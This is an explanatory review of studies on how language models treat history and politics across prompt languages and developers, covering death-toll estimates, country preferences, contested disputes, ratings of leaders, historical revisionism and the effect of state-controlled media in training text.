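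Steinert and Kazenwadel collected Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes and found that GPT-3.5's estimates in both Hebrew and Arabic were significantly higher than the reported tolls. The Arabic reports agreed with the conflict database, which relies largely on international media. The Hebrew answers therefore overstated the deaths rather than playing them down, though by less than the Arabic answers did.

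Steinert and Kazenwadel argue that this happened because GPT-3.5 could not connect a particular strike with its death toll, and instead gave figures from deadlier, better-known attacks or running totals for a whole war. In the Turkish case, by contrast, their search of Turkish news found a death toll for only one of the 50 strikes on Kurds. When asked in Turkish about these strikes, GPT-3.5 often described how the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave.

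### Which countries the models choose

In the tests so far, researchers chose which place to ask about. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) instead looked at which countries models mention when the question names none. They put 1,320 such questions to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, in 24 languages. The questions cover 66 subjects, from etiquette and food to colonialism and national heroes. Another model listed the countries mentioned in each answer, and its lists were right for 98% of the 264 answers the researchers checked by hand.

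On average, 66% of the answers mentioned a country where the language of the question is official. The figure was 31% for English and 83% for Assamese. Among other countries, the answers mentioned Japan most often, followed by the United States and India. In English, 27% of the answers mentioned Japan and 19% the United States. Excluding questions in Japanese, the answers mentioned Japan more often than the United States in 12 languages and less often in 11, including Korean, Hindi and Swahili.

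The United States came first for history questions. A plausible reason is that a great deal of English writing covers its modern history, which makes it a likely example in answers about social movements and national leaders, while Japan is a stock example of a distinctive culture and suits questions about crafts or manners.

The language of the question matters partly because models have much more text to learn from in some languages than in others. On average, a model mentioned 157 different countries and regions in English but only 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, the number of places mentioned had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl. In languages with little text, models mostly named the home country or named no place at all, as in 31% of the Hausa answers.

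Someone who asks in Amharic about wedding customs may well want to read about Ethiopia, so a preference for the home country isn't necessarily a fault. This preference also contrasts with the earlier paper *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, in which Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture to questions in other languages. Models may have improved since then, but the two studies also asked different questions.

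#### When the concentration appears

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight base models with the assistants made from them, using English questions only. The average number of answers that mentioned Japan rose from 148 to 341, and the number that mentioned the United States rose from 299 to 343. But the base models gave no usable answer to 243 questions on average, compared with 13 for the assistants. As a share of usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from 14% to 26%, while those of the United States fell from 28% to 26%, so the growing concentration was, on average, mostly due to Japan.

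For the Allen Institute's Olmo models, the researchers could also test the intermediate stage, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table gives the share of usable answers that mentioned each country, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Country | Base model | After SFT | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Japan | 5% | 12% | 13% |
| OLMo-2-7B | United States | 8% | 49% | 45% |
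| OLMo-2-32B | Japan | 5% | 28% | 17% |
| OLMo-2-32B | United States | 19% | 30% | 29% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Japan | 5% | 32% | 37% |
| Olmo-3-7B | United States | 26% | 17% | 13% |

Most of the change occurred during SFT, although the country that gained most varied by model. The assistants mentioned more countries in total than the base models did, but spread their answers less evenly among them. Counting countries alone would therefore have made the answers seem more diverse after post-training.

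The base models needed a different prompt, with worked examples, and this could have affected the comparison. When the researchers gave three of the Olmo assistants the base models' prompt, Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The AI company Cohere (2026) looked for cultural content in samples of the datasets developers use for pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), alignment and reasoning, and called what it found a "culture funnel". If the SFT examples draw on fewer cultures than the pretraining text, an assistant could learn from them which countries to use as examples, even though the pretraining text covered many others.

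### Minority histories

Counting countries can't show whether a model mentions the minorities within them. When the question was in Basque, 78% of the answers mentioned a country where Basque is official, but an answer about flamenco in Seville would count the same as one about the bombing of Guernica, since both are in Spain.

In *How LLMs Handle Cultural Bias*, Shujaa, Dorleon and Tang (2026) tested seven models on historical narratives about Asian minorities. They found gender stereotyping, linguistic ethnocentrism (treating one language as the standard) and epistemic bias (giving some groups' knowledge less weight). These are mostly faults of interpretation rather than of fact. They warn that using such models in libraries and archives could further marginalize minority perspectives.

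The airstrike study also provides quantitative evidence about how models cover a minority's history. Turkish speakers who asked about Kurdish deaths sometimes got an answer about Turkish deaths instead. Answers in Kurdish acknowledged the strikes more reliably, but that is little help to people who can't read Kurdish.

### What a shortage of training text explains

A shortage of text best explains missing facts. If the Turkish press rarely reports how many Kurds an airstrike killed, a model has little Turkish text from which to learn the number. This depends on how much text there is about the event, rather than how much there is in the language overall. The attacker's language produced the lower estimates in both conflicts, although Turkish has many more speakers than Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic.

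A scarcity of writing about a subject only partly explains wrong facts. A model may lack an obscure airstrike's death toll because few people wrote about it, but the false number it gives instead comes from widely covered attacks. Other errors have little to do with scarcity. GPT-4 Turbo did worse on Europe than on Central and South Asia, and worse on recent centuries than on the Stone Age. On one question in the Polish exam, most of the models recognized the documents but could not work out which was the oldest.

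The preference for Japan is the hardest to explain by the amount of training text. Russian and German each make up about 6% of Common Crawl and Japanese about 5%, but the English answers mentioned Japan ten times as often as Germany and fifty times as often as Russia. Even after pretraining, the Olmo base models mentioned Japan in only 5% of their usable answers. Adding more text about Mali to the pretraining data could help a model answer a question about the Mali Empire correctly, but the model might still choose Osaka over Timbuktu when a user asks for an example of a great trading city without specifying a region.

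## Contested history across languages and developers

Brazilians and Americans can agree on when the Wright brothers and Alberto Santos-Dumont first flew and still disagree about who invented the airplane. *Same question, different history* (2026) tested models on disputed inventions and found that whom they credit can depend on the prompt language. For example, a model may mention Santos-Dumont when asked in Portuguese but not when asked in English. An earlier study, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), covered 251 territorial disputes in 49 languages and also found that models' answers changed with the language.

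A model's answer about contested history can get every date right and still favor one country's account. Auditors have looked for this bias by varying the language of the question, the developer of the model, or the form of the answer.

### How models describe political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, tested how models portray political figures when not asked for an opinion. They chose 3,991 people from Pantheon, a database of notable people drawn from Wikipedia. All were born after 1850, lived past 1920, and had Wikipedia summaries in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The researchers asked 19 models of the 2024 generation, from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East, about these people in whichever of the six languages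 each model supported.

The test first gives a model a simple request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then receives its own description, attributed to "someone", and rates what the writer probably thinks of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. In pilot tests, models often refused when the researchers asked directly for a moral evaluation.

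Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English description of Snowden covers the documents he leaked in 2013, the surveillance programs they exposed, the American espionage charges against him and his asylum in Russia. It also says that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor. In the second stage, Claude rated the text "neutral", which counts as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To connect people with political ideas, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and choose from 61 tags. Snowden received eight, including support for human rights, criticism of the United States and a positive view of Russia. His score of 0.5 counts toward Claude's English average for each of those tags. If Claude had described him more admiringly, all eight averages would have risen slightly, including the one for people friendly to Russia, even if the admiration had nothing to do with Russia.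 Averaging over many people reduces the effect of such coincidences but does not remove systematic tagging errors.

Each combination of model and language has 61 averages. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these sets of averages differ most. The main axis explained 54.7% of the variance and ran, in their interpretation, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explained 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. These percentages measure variation between the sets of averages, not how much of a model's writing about a politician is ideological.

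#### Differences by language and region

The models gave similar results in English, French and Spanish. In these languages, they were more favorable than in the others to people associated with human rights, equality, minority groups, environmentalism and the European Union. In Chinese, they were more favorable to people who support China and more negative about its critics. In Russian, they favored supporters of Russia, nationalization and centralized power, and in Arabic they favored advocates of free markets. These differences are relative, because Buyl and colleagues subtracted each tag's and each language's average before comparing. A model could describe human rights activists warmly in all six languages and still appear less favorable to them in Russian.

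Grouping the models by where their developers are based gave similar results, with models from Arab countries differing most from the rest. The researchers also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, and listed the people whose ratings differed most. Of these people, the American models gave higher ratings mostly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

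Models from the same country differed too. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favorable to people with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok was more favorable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. Few people would have predicted this grouping from the companies' public reputations, so the paper's title describes the differences between regions better than those between American companies. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those associated with economic planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba builds for an international market and Baidu for a domestic one.

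The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* later published the study. Interviewed for Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, co-author Tijl De Bie acknowledged that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but argued that they could matter given how widely people use these models. Testing this claim would require measuring readers' opinions as well as models' answers.

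### Separating the developer from the language

Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English changes both the developer's country and the language. The regional averages have a similar problem. The two Arabic-oriented models answered only in Arabic and English, while several Western models answered only in English, French and Spanish, so language may explain some of the difference between regions. The comparison of Gemini with Grok avoids this problem because both answered in English.

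Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate "model bias", where answers match the country of the model's main training language, from "inference bias", where answers match the language of the question. They tested GPT-4 and four small open models, built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, and asked every model questions in all four languages.

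Their first test had 70 factual questions, such as "What is your country's name?" The prompt language usually affected the answers more than the model's origin did. Human checkers found that 56% of the English answers from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 matched the facts for the United States and 9% matched those for China. This is weak evidence of bias, because a model has no country and it is reasonable to guess from the language which country a user has in mind.

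The second test covered four disputes in East Asia. Two concern islands, Dokdo/Takeshima (South Korea and Japan) and Senkaku/Diaoyu (China and Japan). The third is about the "comfort women", Koreans whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War, and the fourth is about whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. Here the model's origin mattered more, at least for the Korean and Chinese models. The Korean model's answers usually favored Korea whatever the language, but the Japanese model's answers did not consistently favor Japan.

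The biases associated with prompt language and developer are not simply additive. Qwen1.5 assigned the kingdom of Goguryeo to China when asked in Chinese, as we would expect from either bias. It also did so in Korean, but in Japanese and English it mostly assigned Goguryeo to Korea. If answers shifted towards the views of the prompt language's speakers, Korean prompts should have been the most likely to produce the Korean position.

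Kim and Kim also found that the Chinese and American models tended to side with Korea on the comfort women. They count this as alignment with Korea's stance, but documents and testimony establish that the abuse took place, so the models may have been following the evidence. No comparable evidence settles who owns an uninhabited island. The sample is also very small, since each model answered each of the 16 questions only once per language.

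In *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, Celli and Samal (2025) held the language constant by giving three American and three Chinese models the same English prompt. The models had to use numerical codes to describe Iran, the United States, China, Russia and France at 50-year intervals from 1600 to 2000. One code recorded the basis of elite power in each society. The Chinese models more often chose force, while the American models more often chose wealth or the management of opinion.

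Differences in accuracy complicate this result. Celli and Samal found factual errors in 8.8% of the Chinese models' records and 1.8% of the American models' records. One record placed the Qing dynasty in 1600, decades too early. One small model, Yi-1.5, made 21 of the Chinese models' 24 errors. Each model also produced its history only once, so the study doesn't show how much a second attempt would have differed.

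### How the format of the question changes the stance

Kim and Kim asked about each dispute in four ways, including an open question about the model's opinion and a forced choice between the two countries. On the three disputes that involve Korea, the Korean model chose Korea in 11 of 12 forced choices across the four languages. When asked the open question, it backed Korea only twice, and its other ten answers were refusals, balanced accounts or irrelevant replies. A user who asks an ordinary question about Dokdo would therefore see much less of the model's preference than the forced choices suggest.

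In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) examined the effect of answer format more closely. They worked with a medieval historian on 14 debatable statements, such as "The Treaty of Trianon in 1920 was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population." They gave these to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. Each model answered yes or no, rated its agreement from 1 to 10, and wrote an essay of up to 500 words. Another model rated the stance of each essay.

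The models often reversed their stance between formats, for example by answering yes and then giving a low agreement score. This is probably partly because the yes-or-no prompt forbade "It depends", so a model whose answer would fall in between had to choose yes or no and could go either way. The essays allow room for both sides, but reducing an essay to one number discards most of that information. The paper describes the judge as rating nuance, neutrality and accuracy, but the prompt printed in the paper covers only how far the essay agrees with the statement.

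Even with the format fixed, the answers sometimes changed between runs. Over four identical runs, the models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. A difference between one English answer and one Hungarian answer could therefore disappear if the question were asked again.

Some differences between languages were too large for that explanation. Agreement with the most common answer across all models and languages was only 0.38 in Hungarian on the statement that Transylvania was "predominantly Romanian" in 1918. In Russian, it was 0.31 on whether a Romanized population remained in Dacia after the Roman withdrawal, and 0.15 on whether the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable". Agreement across languages was almost perfect that the Antonescu regime was responsible for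 its crimes in the Holocaust.

Cocu and colleagues attribute the differences to national narratives in each language's training text. That explanation fits the Hungarian result on Transylvania well, but the Russian result on Ceaușescu less obviously. Wording could have contributed to both results, since "predominantly" can mean a slim majority or a large one, and a translation could easily soften "irrefutable".

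#### Naming the countries

The audits above named the countries or people in dispute. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested whether models favor a country's account of an event even when nothing identifies whose account it is. Their data cover 109 events from 55 conflicts, mostly between the 18th and early 21st centuries, and each event involves two of four powers. Of these events, 29 involve the USSR and China, 25 the USSR and the United States, 19 Britain and China, 14 the United States and China, 11 Britain and the United States, and 11 Britain and the USSR.

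For each event, the model was given a neutral description and two statements, each written from one country's point of view. It could choose either statement, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading. The researchers repeated every question three times. In further versions, they labeled each statement with its country or swapped the labels, so that the American view was attributed to China and vice versa.

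The table gives the results for the United States and China as percentages of 42 answers. In the first two versions, the remaining answers called the two statements equally correct or said both were wrong.

| Model | No names: US view | No names: Chinese view | Correct names: US view | Correct names: Chinese view | Swapped names: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81 | 19 | 71 | 21 | 43 |
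| GigaChat Max (Russia) | 71 | 14 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31 | 21 | 24 | 14 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29 | 24 | 38 | 14 | 76 |

When the countries were not named, GPT-4o mini and the Russian model GigaChat strongly preferred the American view. GigaChat also preferred it to the Soviet view 64% of the time, so a model does not necessarily take the side of its developer's country. Naming the countries affected the models differently. GigaChat shifted from preferring the American view to calling both views equally correct, while Llama became more likely to pick the American view. For events between Britain and the United States, naming the countries raised GPT-4o mini's preference for the American view from 76% to 91%, but raised how often Qwen called both views equally correct from 9% to 73%.

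When the country names were swapped, three of the four models often rejected both statements. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models were confused, but rejecting both is a sensible response when each statement is attributed to the wrong country. The rejections suggest that these models' answers depended on both the names and the arguments, since a model that used only the arguments would have answered as it did without names.

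Asking the models to be unbiased changed little. Telling them to answer as a "Chinese patriot" moved at least 93% of their choices to the Chinese view when the names were absent. This shows that the models can play a role, but not how they answer by default.

The preference for American statements when the countries are unnamed is hard to interpret because one statement may be more moderate, better argued or closer to the evidence, and a careful historian might also prefer it. The researchers drafted some of the texts with Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini before revising them, so those models may have affected how persuasive each side sounds. One of the researchers works at Sber AI, and GigaChat is a Sberbank product. If historians rated the statements for accuracy and tone without knowing the models' choices, their ratings would show how much of the preference is for a country rather than for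 a better statement.

### Ratings of leaders in English and Mandarin

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about the current leaders of 197 states. They adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether the respondent approves of the leader's handling of the economy. The models answered on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a favorability score from −1 to 1. They used an established database of political regimes to determine which leaders counted as authoritarian.

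The table shows three of the models and the average of all eight, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | English: authoritarian | English: democratic | Mandarin: authoritarian | Mandarin: democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of eight models | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

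All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, by 0.17 on average. Ratings of democratic leaders also rose, by 0.10, so more than half of the increase was not specific to authoritarian leaders. The models may simply have given more positive answers in Mandarin, or the translation may have made positive answers more likely. The gap between the two groups of leaders still narrowed, from 0.17 to 0.11. DeepSeek showed this most clearly, because its ratings rose only for authoritarian leaders. For Gemini and Grok, the gap widened slightly.

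Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked language models to name role models of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. Many of the names were political figures, of whom 36% were authoritarian in the English answers and 42% in the Mandarin answers. The authoritarian figures included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. The models may have interpreted "role model" as a famous national figure. When the researchers added a definition that required good conduct, authoritarian names became less common but did not disappear.

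### Denial and softening

The studies so far mostly compare accounts without treating one as false. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested models on events about which a government or movement has promoted a documented distortion. They collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions and wrote a factual and a revisionist account of each. A model then turned every event into 11 writing tasks, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post.

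Five small and medium-sized models completed the tasks, and three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account. By majority vote, the judges failed 10.6% of Grok 3 mini's answers, 11.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 31.6% of Mistral 7B's. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failed answers endorsed the revisionist account outright, which is about 1% of all answers even for Mistral 7B.

Answers softened events much more often, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" or a state-caused famine "agricultural difficulties". Such euphemism or omission made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures. Grok 3 mini's most common failure was to treat the factual and revisionist accounts as equally valid. A reader who knows little about an event can't easily notice either fault, because the individual sentences may be true.

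Failure rates varied widely by task. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages. Some of this variation comes from the tasks themselves, since a 280-character post has to omit most of what happened and a debate exercise calls for both sides.

Some failures look more like gaps in knowledge than revisionism. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals, and Soviet officials hid the disaster. One model, asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident from that year, described a dam breach that never happened. The request did not name Kyshtym, so the model probably invented an accident because it could not identify the right one.

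When the researchers explicitly requested the revisionist version, between 80.7% and 96.9% of the answers failed, which they call a systemic failure. The result shows that people who want propaganda can get it from these models, but not how the models answer people who ask in good faith. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, permits a persuasive essay in favor of Stalin on request. A stricter rule would block some propaganda, but it would also block legitimate uses, such as a teacher's example of how denial works.

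The absolute failure rates depend heavily on the judge. For GPT-4.1 mini's answers to neutral prompts, one judge found a rate of 8.3% and another found 28.2%. That gap is almost as wide as the one between the best and worst of the five models by majority vote. The judges agreed more on which models were best and worst. In a check of 30 answers, the judges' majority matched the human majority 86.2% of the time. The factual accounts also add uncertainty, because Ortu and colleagues wrote them without professional historians and mostly from English-language or Western scholarship.

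Comparisons between countries are even less certain. Seven countries account for 84.2% of the events, and Iran's failure rate, the highest, is based on one event. The rates for Germany (11.4%) and Russia (12.2%) are more reliable because each country has many events. Both rates are low even though the two countries' crimes have often been denied, perhaps because so many writers have rebutted the denials.

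*High-Risk Memories?* (2026) compared chatbot answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine across languages, which Ortu and colleagues did not do. Google's Bard was almost twice as likely to give an inaccurate answer in Russian as in Ukrainian or English. ChatGPT's accuracy varied less. The chatbots generally did better on broad questions about the Holocaust than on particular episodes. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so these results describe early chatbots rather than current ones.

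### Agreement among models

Asking several models can help a reader avoid one model's slant only if the models' errors differ. In *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, Celli and Spathoulas (2025) gave three models and groups of three Italian students short descriptions of 106 decades in the history of places such as Rome, China and Mexico, and asked them to assign each decade to a phase in a theory of how societies rise and fall.

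The models agreed with each other much more than the students did under a five-phase scheme (kappa of 0.330 against 0.091), but slightly less under a three-phase scheme (0.228 against 0.253). Whether the models agree more than people therefore depends on the scheme. The students also had no training in history, and historians might have agreed with each other more.

Agreement also does not establish accuracy, as the study's test case for cultural bias illustrates. The description of China in the 1960s mentions the chaos of the Cultural Revolution and the persecution of millions. All the students labeled the decade a crisis or decline, as did Gemini 1.5 Flash, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 chose growth or rise. Celli and Spathoulas call "crisis" Eurocentric and treat "growth" as the unbiased answer because the theory classes the decade as a time of new social cohesion. But China's Communist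 Party condemned the Cultural Revolution as a disaster in 1981, so the students' answer may not reflect a European prejudice, even though it departs from the theory.

Newer models may be converging further. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and readers picked from texts. On its agreement scale, a pair of 2024 models scored 0.056 and a pair of 2026 models scored 0.178. Models' agreement with readers also rose, but it stopped rising once it was about as high as agreement between two readers. The task was not about history, but if the same holds for historical judgments, agreement among three current models would be weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent historians.

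### What could explain a difference between developers

In Buyl and colleagues' study, Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Hong Kong opposition politicians lower than American models answering in English did. The training text may explain the difference, since Chinese text from the mainland contains more criticism of these politicians and a Chinese developer may use more of it. Chinese developers may also have trained their models to comply with government rules on what models may say. Translation may also contribute, because "Tell me about" and "very negative" may not have exactly the same force in both languages.

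Each model also rated its own description, so a low score can mean that the description was hostile or that the model rated it harshly. Suppose a Chinese and an American model write equally neutral texts about an activist, but the Chinese model treats the words "convicted" and "protest" as signs of disapproval. It would then give its text a lower score. Having every model rate every description, or having bilingual people rate a sample, would reveal such differences in rating. GPT-4's tags could not cause the difference for an individual politician, but they could affect how the researchers describe the overall pattern.

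Buyl and colleagues argue that differences between regions reflect design choices as well as the text available in each language. That is plausible, but their "design choices" include the selection of training text, so the argument doesn't separate the effects of text from those of developers' rules. They did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. *Same question, different history* similarly concludes from the wide variation between models that the effect of language is "a design outcome rather than an inevitability". The variation shows that the effect can be larger or smaller, but it could result from choices developers made without history in mind.

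Even a well-chosen comparison of finished models leaves several possible causes. Celli and Samal cite research in which Chinese models often followed censorship guidelines when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This nearly rules out translation as the cause, since the words can be the same in both scripts. But the difference could arise because developers trained the models to follow the rules mainly in Simplified characters, or because the models learned from mainland text in one script and Taiwanese text in the other.

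Comparing two models with the same pretraining can help narrow down the cause of a difference. Celli and Samal's American group included R1 1776, which the company Perplexity made by training the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 further to remove censorship. A consistent difference between these two models would point to the later training. Their codes for elite power correlated at only 0.34, but random error explains this at least as well as the later training does. Each model was run only once, and their codes for the size of each country's territory, which removing censorship should not affect, correlated even less, at 0.27.

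Like the survey comparisons, these audits measure only the combined effect of training text, rules and later training. To isolate one cause, researchers have to change only that cause, for example by adding state media to the training text of one copy of a model but not another.

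## Tracing a slant to state-controlled media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of state media by adding it to a model's training text. The experiment is the third of six linked studies in their paper *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They argue that governments that control the press at home also affect the answers of American chatbots, because developers train them on text from a web that those governments have helped to fill. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the researchers write in a 2026 article for general readers, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority), that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in the past.

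Five of the six studies concern China, which has one of the lowest press freedom scores in the world and produces a great deal of online text. Researchers can also trace some of its newspaper articles to scripts that the government wrote.

### Official wording in training data

For the first study, the researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles published on the central government's instructions, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for this text in the almost 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article to suggest copying.

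About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned soccer or the weather. It ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword, for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, including past leaders such as Mao Zedong.

Most of the matched documents share some passages with a state-coordinated article but are not reprints, and only 12% came from a known government or news site, so official wording has spread well beyond official pages. Waight and colleagues note that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this understates Wikipedia's presence because other sites copy its text too. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in much the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

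CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training text and may have filtered out state-coordinated media. The second study therefore tested whether the companies' models could complete official phrases from memory. The researchers gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of 20-word phrases, about 1,000 typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed the others. The state-coordinated phrases were less predictable by a statistical measure, so the models were probably not just guessing.

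If a model can finish a phrase from state media, its training text very probably contained that phrase, though not necessarily in a state newspaper, because foreign journalists and critics also quote official statements. A model can also reproduce a slogan without its other answers becoming more favorable to the government.

### Adding state media to a model's training

To test whether this text changes a model's answers, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves. They chose Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

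- scripted news articles
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- general web text from CulturaX, without the documents that matched state-coordinated media

Each version then went through the same English-language post-training. After every 6,400 documents, the researchers asked the model 144 questions about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favorable to China's government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text.

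After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure doesn't measure how much more favorable the answers were, but some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web documents both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 other state news articles answered no and called China's system a hybrid. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

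All three sets of documents made the answers more favorable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted and other state news covered similar topics and dates, so the difference between their effects most likely comes from the wording and viewpoint of the scripts. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in English and other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

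The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can cause a slant, but weak evidence of how large the slant is in commercial models. The Chinese documents came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, and text that comes late tends to influence a model more. A commercial developer would normally mix such documents with a lot of other text.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that when researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it replied that this depends on how one defines democracy.

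In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages. They saw both answers in one language, without knowing which was a translation. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, no different from chance. The other subjects served as a control because models may simply be more positive in Chinese, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' ratings of democratic leaders suggested.

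The researchers repeated the comparison with more questions and models, using GPT-4o to judge the GPT answers and Claude 3 Opus to judge the Claude ones. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favorable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. Using a model to judge its own family's answers is a weakness, but correcting the results with a sample of human ratings hardly changed them. Several models also gave answers more favorable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, while the results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

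The fifth study used questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, every model was more favorable in Chinese. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half were for help with writing such as school essays and work documents. A slant could therefore reach people who never use a chatbot, through documents that carry a chatbot user's name.

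These comparisons can't show that state media is the cause. People who write in Chinese may be more favorable to China than people who write in English, even without instructions from the government. Censorship may matter as much as propaganda, because a model can't learn from criticism that censors have removed. Searching the training text for matches to state media would miss this effect.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

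In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so that local media would probably supply much of the political text in that language. This rule excludes the Arab states because they share a language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

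The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favorable. In the freest countries, the answers differed little, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it doesn't reflect a general tendency to write more positively in some languages. It mostly persisted when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

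This is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in other ways that could affect the text in their languages, such as wealth and how many people write online.

### Why the argument needs all six studies

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other, "possibly more benign, explanations", but argue that media control explains all six results better than any alternative. Patriotism among ordinary Chinese writers could explain why commercial models are more favorable to China in Chinese, but not why scripted news changed Llama 2 more than other state news on the same topics did. A company might train its model to be polite about the Chinese government in Chinese, but it is harder to see why both OpenAI and Anthropic would make their models more favorable to governments across dozens of languages, roughly in line with how little press freedom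 each country has.

The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from Llama 2 to commercial models. The most direct test would be to train two large models from scratch, one with state media and one without, but this is prohibitively expensive. The evidence that state media in the training text shifts answers in a government's favor is strong, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the slant in GPT or Claude comes from it.

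### Results for newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had retired most of the models in it. The researchers therefore repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website.

*Model Audit*, a page on the site, reports results for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models judged the answers, which reduces the concern about models judging answers from their own family.

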